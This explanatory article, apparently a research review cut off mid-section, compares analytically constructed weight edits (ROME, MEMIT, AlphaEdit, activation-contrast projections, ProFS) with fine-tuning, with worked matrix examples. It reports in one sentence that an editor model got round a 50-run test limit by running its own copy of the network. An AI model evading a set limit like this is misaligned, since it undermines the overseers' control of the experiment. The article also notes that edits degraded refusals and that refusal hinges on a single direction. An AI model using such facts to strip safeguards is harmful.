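# Can behavioral weight edits be constructed analytically instead of found by training?

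## What is a behavioral weight edit, and what would it mean to construct one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Developers who want to change a model's behavior usually train it further. They supply examples of the behavior they want, and an optimization procedure adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles the examples. Researchers have also found ways to compute some weight changes directly, by applying a formula to measurements of the network's internal activity.

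A computed weight change takes little compute to apply and, unlike a trained one, comes with a reason for each of its numbers. There is a well-developed method for computing edits to single facts. It is much less clear to what extent formulas can change behaviors, such as flattering the user or repeating the same sentence endlessly, and how much supposedly direct methods still rely on trial and error.

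### The parts that an edit changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. The network carries a vector for each token, a list of 896 numbers in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's initial representation and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each block takes a linear projection of the stream and adds its output back. An added vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit in a middle layer can influence every later layer. But the later layers are nonlinear, so doubling the vector need not double the change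 in the text.

Many weight edits target the MLP block, and much of that work relies on a reading of the block by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The block has two matrices, K and V, with a simple nonlinear function f between them:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Each row of K is a key, and its product with the incoming vector x measures how well x matches it. Each row of V is a value. The block's output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by the match of its key, so a unit whose key matches well adds its value to the residual stream and a unit whose key matches poorly adds next to nothing. (Attention has keys and values too, which are a different thing.)

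Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 units per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to fragments ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 13 to fragments ending in a time range. But a typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of a layer's units, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every unit's top prediction. Someone can fairly easily add a new key and value to such a block, but is much less likely to find an existing behavior stored in one unit.

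Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the same idea to a whole matrix. A weight matrix W turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. If it turns k₁ into v₁, k₂ into v₂ and so on, we can treat it as a store of those key-value pairs. Here the key is the full vector of unit activations that enters the MLP's second matrix, and the value is the full vector that comes out. In both versions, the key is the input pattern that activates an association, and the value is the vector that the block outputs in response. Editing an association means changing W's output for one key while changing its other outputs as little as possible.

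### Rank, with a small example

A weight edit, or delta, is the difference between a model's weights after and before a change: ΔW = W' − W. The simplest kind is a matrix of the form u vᵀ, where the vector v has as many entries as the input and the vector u has as many as the output. Its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. This matrix has rank one because all its outputs lie along the direction u. The rank of any delta is the smallest number of such matrices that add up to it.

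Let W be a 2×2 matrix, u the vector (1, −2), and v the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

```
W  = [ 2   1 ]     u vᵀ = [  0.6   0.8 ]     W' = [  2.6   1.8 ]
     [ 0   3 ]            [ -1.2  -1.6 ]          [ -1.2   1.4 ]
```

| Input x | Overlap v·x | Output before, Wx | Output after, W'x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the pattern v itself | 1 | (2, 2.4) | (3, 0.4) |
| (0.8, −0.6), orthogonal to v | 0 | (1, −1.8) | (1, −1.8) |
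| (1, 0), partly overlapping v | 0.6 | (2, 0) | (2.6, −1.2) |

The edit adds u, multiplied by the overlap between the input and v. It adds all of u when the input is v and none when the input is orthogonal to v. The bottom row shows how side effects arise. Inputs in a real model are seldom exactly orthogonal to v, and the edit adds part of u for each one that isn't.

All four entries of W changed, although one of the three outputs did not. Edits to full-size models also change many weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) notes that a rank-one update to one MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B changes about 4.4 million entries but is specified by only about 5,800 numbers. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how complicated an edit is, and it is no better a guide to the edit's effect. In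 *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model edited a smaller one for mathematics in three independent runs, all of which ended up changing the same matrix. Accuracy on unseen problems rose by 29.45 percentage points with an edit to 1,023 values, by 5.00 points with an edit to 1,037,572 values, and by 27.30 points with an edit to 1,981,083 values.

### Trained edits

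Fine-tuning finds a delta by gradient descent, without anyone specifying beforehand what the delta should look like. The developer supplies examples and a loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the desired text. At each step, the computer calculates which direction of change in the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves them slightly in that direction.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

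W' = W + BA

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d and k. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the delta BA is zero when training begins. After training, one can add BA to W and run the model at its usual speed. The LoRA experiments showed that r could be as low as one or two in GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank as high as 12,288. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a later set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning (training on rewards) it did so even at rank one.

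The product BA is a sum of r terms of the form u vᵀ, so a rank-one LoRA update to a matrix has the same form as the edit in the example above. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can also be written as a key-value system over its training examples, where each example contributes an input pattern and a correction to the output. Unlike a formula applied once, though, training computes each correction from the state that all the earlier corrections produced.

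Comparing the behavior of the edited models is a safer way to compare a trained edit with a constructed one than comparing their deltas entry by entry, even when the deltas have the same shape. An entry-by-entry comparison can mislead because many different weight settings encode the same function, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer together with their outgoing weights changes the weight matrices but not the output. Even two training methods can produce weight matrices with very different structure, as *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found for the two methods in its title.

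### Facts and behaviors

The best-studied edits change facts. Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and one of their edits changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. Such a request already specifies much of the edit. The subject's name gives the input pattern, the new object gives the token the model should produce, and a few prompts will show whether the edit worked.

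A behavior is a disposition that appears across many prompts. Examples include sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the truth), toxicity, and looping, in which a reasoning model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. A behavior isn't tied to a single triggering name or a single output token, and how often it appears depends on the prompts. To get the inputs for a formula, an editor has to choose a sample of prompts and measure which internal patterns accompany the behavior.

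The two kinds of edit can also call for different keys. Editing a fact about the Space Needle needs a narrow key, so that the model's facts about other towers don't change. Fischetti (2026), in *Just sort it! A note on the LP behind rank-one anti-loop edits*, examined a rank-one edit that stops a small model from looping, and found that the key v can be built from the eight units whose activation varies least relative to its average. The edit then adds nearly the same amount of u for every input. A key this broad is simple to find, but the edit also affects text that nobody meant to change.

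### Construction, search and the five choices

A constructed edit is one that a stated formula or program computes from measurements of the model, without gradient descent on the weights. Constructing an edit can still involve search, meaning any process in which the scores of earlier candidates shape the final edit. Gradient descent on the weights is only one kind of search. Each choice in an edit can come from a formula, a gradient optimization inside the method, or trial and selection.

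A formula gives the difference between a model's average internal states on two sets of texts. A formula also gives the solution to a least-squares problem. Although that solution minimizes an error, algebra finds it in one step, with no search through candidates.

An inner optimization runs gradient descent on something other than the weights, and fact editing is the standard example. Meng and colleagues insert a new association by formula, but they find the value to insert by running gradient descent on a vector until the model gives the desired answer. The insertion is closed form, but calling the whole method "closed form" overstates it. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes such methods as combining statistics from running the model with gradient-optimized target vectors.

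Trial and selection needs no gradient. Someone makes several candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Any point where this happens is a selection step, even if it only involves trying a few layers and strengths. *Self-WSP* (2026), in which a small model proposes changes to its own weights, uses selection explicitly. The procedure keeps an edit only if the edited model solves enough additional practice questions across two batches combined and does no worse on either batch.

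*Self-WSP* belongs to a recent line of work called weight-space programming, in which a language model inspects a network's weights and edits them without gradient descent. These edits are hard to classify from the outside because the editing model mixes calculation with experiment. Hu, Tang and colleagues let their editor run the target model up to 50 times per edit. In one mathematics run, it used 32 of these requests to generate and score answers and 18 to examine probabilities and internal activations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an edit may improve a benchmark because of search rather than any understanding of the network.

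We therefore have to look at each choice in an edit separately to judge how much of the edit is constructed. Every edit involves five choices.

| Choice | What it decides | A computed answer | A searched answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Which layers and matrices change | A rule that names the layer in advance | Try each layer and keep the best |
| Input pattern (v) | Which inputs activate the edit | Average activations on chosen prompts | Try groups of units and compare scores |
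| Output direction (u) | What the edit adds to the stream | Difference between two averages | Gradient descent on a target vector |
| Strength | How much of u to add | The amount that reproduces a measured shift | Try a range of multipliers |
| Stopping point | When the edit is finished | Apply the formula once | Continue until the score stops rising |

One of the baselines in Skianis and Likas combines computed and searched parts. A script, with no language model involved, rewrites a single MLP unit so that Qwen2.5-0.5B performs a task such as naming antonyms without any examples in the prompt. The unit's key responds to the last token of the prompt format, and its value is the shift that worked examples in the prompt would produce in the residual stream. A formula sets the unit's weights so that it adds exactly this shift when the key matches fully and almost nothing when it does not match.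 All of this is computed, but the researchers chose the layer and the scale by testing settings on 30 development items, so the edit's location and strength were found by search.

It is harder to count how many trials an edit took than to tell whether it took any. The same researchers limited their language-model editors to 50 executions of the edited model, but one editor, Gemini 4 Argon, tested candidates on its own re-implementation of the network, where the limit did not apply.

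### What a fair comparison needs

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Writing Weights or Training Them?* that researchers usually test whether an edit changes its target and leaves everything else alone, but judge training by how much of a new task the model learns and, more recently, how much it forgets. Comparing the two methods means applying both sets of tests to each, on the same model.

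Both methods should also have the same data. Skianis and Likas gave every method the same sixteen examples per task, but the information was still not quite equal because the editors were strong language models that had already learned the tasks. In about half of the runs, the editors also added examples of their own, which in the extreme case covered 98 percent of the hidden test inputs. Items used to choose a layer or a learning rate also count as data, and the final test has to exclude them because the candidate that scores best on them will have done so partly by luck. In experiments by Hu, Tang and colleagues, one candidate edit to a 9-billion-parameter model gained 4.63 points on the general-knowledge questions available during the search but lost 0.74 points on the held-out test.

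A matched random control answers a different worry, that any disturbance of a certain size in a certain place might have done the job. It is an edit with the same size, location and rank as the real one but a random direction or arrangement. Yang and colleagues took a published edit that had raised a small model from 0 to an average of 28.3 correct answers on 128 spatial questions, and shuffled the entries of its delta:

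W' = W + shuffle(ΔW)

Shuffling keeps every number in the delta, and therefore its overall size, and destroys only the arrangement. Two shuffled versions scored 1 and 3, which is good evidence that the arrangement mattered. Shuffling a low-rank delta generally raises its rank, so for a rank-one edit, a random u and v of the right lengths make a stricter control. A control can also show that a result is weaker than it looks. When GPT-6 Astra added a further edit to the improved model, the edited model got 31 answers correct on the same questions and 65 of 200 on a second task, while a random perturbation of the same size gave 26 and 67.

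Testing an edit on new prompt wordings shows whether it works for the task in general or only for the phrasing used to build it. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, edits constructed by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.5 percent in the prompt format they were built for. With a question-and-answer wording, they fell to 13 percent, while a trained rank-one update fell to 48 percent. For a behavior like sycophancy, the equivalent test uses a kind of conversation that was missing from the original sample.

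Finally, an edit can have off-target effects, which are changes on inputs it was not meant to affect. A quick check is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, but an edit can leave perplexity almost unchanged and still damage related skills, so it matters which related skills are tested. Yang and colleagues tested their spatial edits on 128 questions about which of two points on a map is nearer to a third, and then on the same questions, with the same numbers, reworded as comparisons of products by price and weight. If accuracy drops on both sets, the edit has disturbed the distance calculation or the model's use of it, but if it drops only on the map questions, the edited model is reacting to spatial words.

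## How does rank-one editing compute a weight change, and where does it still search?

Meng and colleagues used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to edit a language model so that it outputs Paris as the location of the Space Needle. ROME changes only the second matrix in an MLP block, and part of the method is pure algebra. Most later fact editors build on it.

### The formula

Let W be the matrix, k the key for the subject, and v the value that the matrix should output for that key. (In the earlier example v was an input pattern. From here on it is an output.) The edited matrix W' = W + ΔW has to satisfy W'k = v, which means

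ΔW k = v − Wk

Very many matrices do this, because each row of ΔW has thousands of entries and only one equation to meet. ROME takes the one that disturbs other keys least. For another key x, the edit changes the output by ΔW x, so the quantity to minimize is the average squared length of ΔW x over the keys that occur in ordinary text. That average depends on the keys only through one matrix, C, the average of x xᵀ:

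average of |ΔW x|² = trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

The diagonal of C holds the mean square of each coordinate, and the other entries record which coordinates are active together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys, which they collect by running the model on Wikipedia articles.

Minimizing a quadratic expression under a linear constraint is a textbook problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

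ΔW C = m kᵀ, and so ΔW = m (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where m is a vector of unknown multipliers. The edit has rank one, then, simply because there is only one key to satisfy. Putting this back into the constraint gives m = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the whole update is

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The output direction is v − Wk, the difference between the target output v and the original output Wk. The input pattern is C⁻¹k, which is k with less weight on the directions that are usually most active across inputs.

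For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, C = diag(1, 4), k = (1, 1) and v = (2, 1). The old output Wk is (1, 1), so the missing part, v − Wk, is (1, 0). C⁻¹k is (1, 0.25) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.25. Dividing C⁻¹k by kᵀC⁻¹k gives the input pattern (0.8, 0.2).

```
ΔW = [ 0.8   0.2 ]     W' = [ 1.8   0.2 ]     W'k = [ 2 ]
     [ 0     0   ]          [ 0     1   ]           [ 1 ]
```

Any top row whose two entries add up to 1 would also give the right output for k. But in ordinary text the second coordinate has four times the mean square of the first, so a weight on it adds four times as much mean squared error as an equal weight on the first.

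| Top row of the edit | Output for k | Average squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), which ignores C | (2, 1) | 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 |
| (1, 0), which avoids the busy coordinate | (2, 1) | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2), the ROME edit | (2, 1) | 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8 |

Avoiding the busy coordinate altogether is worse than using it a little, because the quiet one then has to carry the whole change.

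An edit that causes the least disturbance on average can still be large. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split edited matrices into rank-one pieces ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest piece was almost parallel to the ROME edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98), and deleting it restored the original answer for 87 percent of the edits. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20, and deleting the largest piece restored the original answer for 5 percent.

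### Where k, v and the layer come from

The formula needs a key, a value and a matrix to apply them to. Of these, the key is the closest to being measured directly. Meng and colleagues put 20 short random texts in front of the subject's name, run the model, and average the activations at the name's last token. But they still chose this method by comparing alternatives. Edits scored 89.2 on a combined measure of success with the random texts and 86.1 without them, while using longer texts or more of them made no real difference.

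ROME finds the value v by gradient descent, because no such measurement supplies it. The editor knows which word the model should output, but v is a vector in the middle of the network, about thirty nonlinear layers before that word. ROME replaces the MLP block's output at the last token of "Space Needle" with a trial vector, runs the remaining layers and computes a loss. One term of the loss falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The other penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the landmark's location but not what kind of thing the model treats it as. The optimizer adjusts the trial vector for up to 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05.

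Optimizing the target vector v leaves the weights unchanged, so the result still counts as a constructed edit. But the optimization supplies everything that makes the new answer Paris rather than Rome. It also sets the edit's strength, since the formula reproduces v exactly, whatever its length. The algebra makes the search smaller. In GPT-2 XL, gradient descent adjusts 1,600 numbers instead of the roughly 10 million in the matrix. To remove the optimization altogether, an editor would need another source for v, such as the model's own activations under a suitable prompt.

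The layer is chosen by experiment too. Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, in which they add noise to the subject's name until the model loses the right answer, then restore one internal state at a time from a run without noise and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of them. For MLP blocks, the effect centers on layer 18, where they made their edits. They also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token, and success on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18 as well.

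Tracing may not always agree with trial this well, so it may not be a reliable rule for choosing the layer in advance. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and found that activation patching, the family of techniques that includes causal tracing, was of limited use for choosing layers. The best layers depended on the editing method and the size of the change. Some users skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgments about actions, describes edits at the software toolkit's default layer.

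### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeating it works badly. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used ROME to insert 10,000 facts one after another into GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Afterwards the model answered 21.0 percent of the edited questions correctly, down from 26.4 percent before any edits. Their method, MEMIT, reached 96.7 percent.

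MEMIT differs from ROME in two ways. ROME treats the new association as a constraint that W' must meet exactly, whereas MEMIT, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the contrast, relaxes it to a least-squares objective. New and old associations both contribute errors, and the edit minimizes the weighted total. With the new keys as the columns of K₁, and the missing part of each output as the columns of R, the solution is

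ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

λ sets how much the old associations count. For a single key, the result is the ROME edit shrunk by the factor s / (λ + s), where s is kᵀC⁻¹k. In the small example s is 1.25, so with λ = 1 the first output would rise from 1 to 1.56 instead of 2, and with λ = 10 only to 1.11. The best λ can't be derived algebraically. The MEMIT paper gives 15,000 as a typical value, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports runs with 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

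MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the state that each subject should have after layer 8, again by gradient descent. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the shift needed to reach that state, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer because the edit changes the inputs to the next. The gradient descent runs once per fact, for at most 25 steps in the setup of *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, so 10,000 facts can take up to 250,000 steps. The complete edit of GPT-J took about nine hours.

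AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to guarantee that an edit preserves old outputs, rather than trading them off against the new one. If ordinary keys have no component in some direction, an edit that responds only to that direction can't disturb their outputs. Suppose C in the small example had been diag(0, 4). Every ordinary key would then have a first coordinate of zero, and an edit with the top row (1, 0) would have no side effects. AlphaEdit computes a projection matrix P onto all such directions, the null space of the ordinary keys, and restricts the update to them. Since ΔW P x = 0 for every ordinary key x, the old outputs stay exactly as they were.

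In practice, the directions are only nearly unused. With C = diag(1, 4), there is no null space, so perfect protection would rule out every edit. Real networks are closer to this case than to one with an exact null space, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue (its mean square activity, up to scale) falls below 0.01, a cutoff that someone had to choose. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with their method, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent with MEMIT. On neighboring facts, which the edits should have left alone, it scored 67.9, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT and 89.5 before editing. The drop of more than 20 points from the score before editing shows that the guarantee is far from covering everything an editor would want to protect.

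These results hold up within their original range. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same success rates on the original models, but different scores for the consistency of the generated text. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Long runs of edits also harmed the model's general skills and its refusals of unsafe requests, although the edits did not target refusals.

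### From facts to behaviors

All of these methods require the editor to know the answer beforehand. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) points out that this makes ROME and MEMIT unsuitable when a model answers open-ended questions from retrieved documents, because the editor doesn't know the correct answer in advance. Anyone who wants to edit a behavior this way must first restate it as a set of facts.

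Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, used a personality questionnaire to make rank-one edits. They wrote 12 items for each Myers-Briggs trait. The traits form four opposed pairs, such as Thinking and Feeling. One item is a question about whether emotional resonance or factual arguments are more persuasive, followed by the unfinished answer "I usually feel more persuaded by". The subject of the edit is the word "I", and the target is the word "factual". For each item, r-ROME, a variant of ROME that is more stable over repeated edits, writes the association into an MLP matrix. GPT-4o then judged how often the edited model's replies to emotional remarks from everyday conversations expressed the intended trait.

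The comparison included prompting the model with a description of the trait and training it with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, on 10,000 to 23,000 examples per dimension. The rates below are averages over the eight traits.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Edit from 12 items | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| QLoRA training | 0.65 | 0.56 |
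| Edit and prompt together | 0.71 | 0.75 |

On the smaller model, the edit achieved about three quarters of the gain from training, with a tiny fraction of the examples. It worked best where the model initially leaned away from the target trait. The edit raised the rate for Thinking from 0.365 to 0.620, while the prompt alone lowered it to 0.305. On Mistral, a simple prompt did far better than either the edit or training. Even with only 12 sentence completions, then, the edit shifts a disposition that shows up in conversations quite unlike the questionnaire. We can't tell from this comparison whether it uses data better than training does, because the QLoRA models were trained on a different dataset.

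Hwang and colleagues also used search. They optimized a separate value for each item, adjusted r-ROME's settings for the task, and compared different numbers of items. For Thinking, 4 items gave 0.515, 8 gave 0.594, 12 gave 0.620 and 16 gave 0.601. Most edits had little effect on text quality, but the one for Perceiving, a preference for spontaneity, cut rated naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5 and the score on a programming test from 0.14 to 0.10. MEMIT generally produced smaller shifts than r-ROME, even though it is better for editing large numbers of facts.

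Copying one person's judgment is a harder test. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce the scores that each of nine experts had given business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and innovativeness. They applied AlphaEdit with a few of each expert's examples and a description of the expert's background, and compared it with prompting and LoRA. The unedited model matched the experts' exact scores 16.1 percent of the time on average. Worked examples in the prompt raised this to 27.1 percent, AlphaEdit to 29.4 percent and LoRA to 33.3 percent.

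AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five of the nine experts, but never by more than 5 points, and for one expert it lost by almost 26. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing can calibrate a model that is already close to the expert, while a larger change calls for fine-tuning. The first edit raised average accuracy from 16.1 to 21.7 percent, and the average peaked at 25.4 percent after six edits, then fluctuated. That peak is lower than the 29.4 percent in the main comparison, which suggests that the number of edits there varied by expert. If the researchers kept the best number for each expert, some of AlphaEdit's performance is due to selection.

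When Lin and colleagues gave the editor the experts' own statements of their criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. The gains from editing were concentrated in dimensions that a reader can judge from the proposal itself. Accuracy on technical validity rose from 18.2 to 44.5 percent at best, while innovativeness rose from 1.2 to 6.6. The experts' inconsistency was part of the problem. When they scored some proposals again three months later, only 37.5 percent of their scores were the same, so, unlike an edit to a fact, this one had no fixed answers to write into the weights.

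### Fine-tuning on the same facts

The original case for ROME rested partly on fine-tuning's poor results. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on one false fact at a time, the model learned the fact every time, but its score on neighboring facts dropped from 78.1 to 40.4. With ROME, that score was 75.4. Papers on editing treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline for several years, although *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that a lightly modified version could match specialized editors when there were many facts to change.

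*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced the poor results to how researchers had run the baseline. Those researchers had trained the model on one fact until it answered correctly, then moved to the next without returning, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training makes repeated passes over the whole set. Switching to this, with everything else unchanged, raised one fine-tuning method's success on 1,000 facts from 75.3 to 99.7 percent on Llama 3 and from 41.1 to 100 percent on Mistral. Updating on small batches of facts instead of single ones then prevented much of the damage to general skills.

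They compared the repaired version with other editors after 3,000 edits and let each model write its answer freely. Many earlier tests instead used teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct answer so far and checks only the next token. A model can pass such a test and still go wrong when it has to produce the answer itself. These are the results for question-answering facts.

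| Method | Success, Llama 3 8B | Success, Qwen2.5 7B | General skills, Llama 3 (57.3 before) | Seconds per edit, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 39.6% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 2.7% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| Repaired fine-tuning | 99.0% | 98.9% | 57.0 | 0.3 |

Fine-tuning was also faster, since it needs no covariance or projection matrices. But on a set of counterfactual statements, AlphaEdit and MEMIT sometimes did better when irrelevant text preceded the question. Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the random texts that both methods use during optimization. Fine-tuning overtook them once it was also trained with similar texts.

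The winning method also involved a search, and a more explicit one. To decide which weights to train, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 separately at 160 locations and picked one with a good balance of scores. The choice doesn't seem to have been critical. When they reused the location they had found for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in versions with up to 72 billion parameters, without searching again, success stayed above 98 percent.

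Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, also scored generated answers and found a different weakness. After 839 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit gave the new answer 98 percent of the time, but only about a third of the outputs on unrelated prompts remained stable. They attribute this to the input pattern, C⁻¹k, which detects a single key efficiently but is not designed to distinguish a rewording of the question from a different question about the same subject. ROME computes this detector with a formula, whereas ALOE trains it with up to 3,000 gradient steps and optimizes the outputs as well. With the trained detector, stability on unrelated prompts stayed above 98 percent, although the edits carried over to at most 47 percent of rewordings.

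Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. That is a fair defense of ROME, but it doesn't cover MEMIT or AlphaEdit, whose developers present them as ways to keep a model up to date. The comparison also weakens ROME as a scientific tool. Its success at a middle layer was supposed to be evidence that the model stores facts there, but in the 160-location sweep, fine-tuning could insert facts almost perfectly at nearly any layer, in attention blocks as well as MLP blocks. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

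The comparison between fine-tuning and ROME-style editing is also weaker evidence about analytic construction than it appears, because both use gradient descent to find the content of the edit. Fine-tuning optimizes a whole matrix on all the facts together. ROME and its successors optimize one vector for each fact separately, then use a formula to combine the results into a weight change.

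## Can a contrast between activations be turned into a weight edit?

Fact-editing methods use gradient descent to find the vector for a new answer. For a behavior, researchers can often measure a suitable vector instead. They run the model on texts that show the behavior and texts that don't, then take the difference between its internal activations. A short formula can then turn that difference into a weight edit.

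### From two averages to a new matrix

Let h(x) be the residual stream at some layer for a text x, taken at the last token or averaged over all tokens. An activation contrast is the difference between the averages of h over two sets of text:

d = (average over texts with the behavior) − (average over texts without it)

Dividing d by its norm gives a unit vector u. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels in the subtraction, so the sets should differ in the behavior and as little else as possible. In practice they usually also differ in vocabulary or length, and some of that difference ends up in u.

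Many researchers use d while the model runs, adding a multiple of it to the residual stream at every token. They call it a steering vector. Steering leaves the weights alone, but the software that runs the model has to intervene at every step. For a permanent change, an editor can take a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, such as the second matrix of an MLP block, and remove u from everything it writes:

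W' = (I − a u uᵀ) W

Here I is the identity matrix and a sets the strength. With a = 1, this equals removing u from W's output at run time. For any input x,

W'x = Wx − u(uᵀWx)

uᵀW'x = uᵀWx − (uᵀu)(uᵀWx) = 0

The first line is the old output minus its component along u, which is what the software would calculate during a run. The second shows that the result has no component along u, because uᵀu = 1.

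For example, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and let one column of W be (5, 0). Their overlap is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the edit subtracts 3u, or (1.8, 2.4), from the column. This leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose overlap with u is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. With a = 0.5 the column would be (4.1, −1.2), which keeps half of the overlap, and with a = 2 it would be (1.4, −4.8), which changes the overlap to −3.

Multiplying out the formula gives ΔW = −a u (Wᵀu)ᵀ, a rank-one edit with output direction u and input pattern Wᵀu. The editor doesn't have to look for a key, because W determines which inputs make it write along u. But a projection can only remove, weaken or reverse something W already does, so the edit is zero if Wᵀu is zero.

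The equivalence also holds for one matrix at a time. Other blocks, the token embeddings and the bias vectors (constants that some blocks add to their output) can still write along u, so keeping u out of the stream entirely means editing all of them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction, which is a reason to expect large effects from single directions.

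### Removing toxicity

The clearest test of a projection edit against training concerns toxic language. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, introduced a method called ProFS, short for Projection Filter for Subspaces, which removes several directions at once. Its data are pairs of texts, one taken from Wikipedia articles and the other a toxic counterpart that a text generator produced. The method rests on a factor model, which treats the activations for each pair as sums of a few ingredients:

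toxic text: x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + noise

harmless text: x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + noise

The vector μ is a direction common to all text, the columns of B are toxic directions, and the columns of C represent the context (the subject of the text). The numbers in f and g measure how much of each direction a given pair contains. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the context. ProFS then removes the component along μ, which leaves Bf and noise.

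The differences for all pairs form the rows of a matrix T. A singular value decomposition of T finds the direction along which the rows are largest overall, then the next largest at right angles to it, and so on. ProFS keeps the first few of these directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, and applies

P = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + …

W' = (I − P) W

to the second MLP matrix of every layer from a chosen starting point to the end of the network.

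Uppaal and colleagues checked the directions by finding the tokens whose scores each one raises most. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), μ corresponds to commas and words like "the". The first two directions correspond to swearwords and insults, and the next two to words about disclaimers and about nations. These last two groups are subject words, which would have cancelled if the factor model held exactly. They remain because the toxic counterparts often depart from the original subject, so the edit can use only the first two directions.

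Removing μ from the differences before the decomposition is essential. Without that step, the toxicity score fell to 9.9 percent, far lower than with it, but only because the edit removed the model's basic grammar as well as its toxicity. The model wrote nonsense, and its perplexity was 94.9 instead of 32.5.

### The link to preference training

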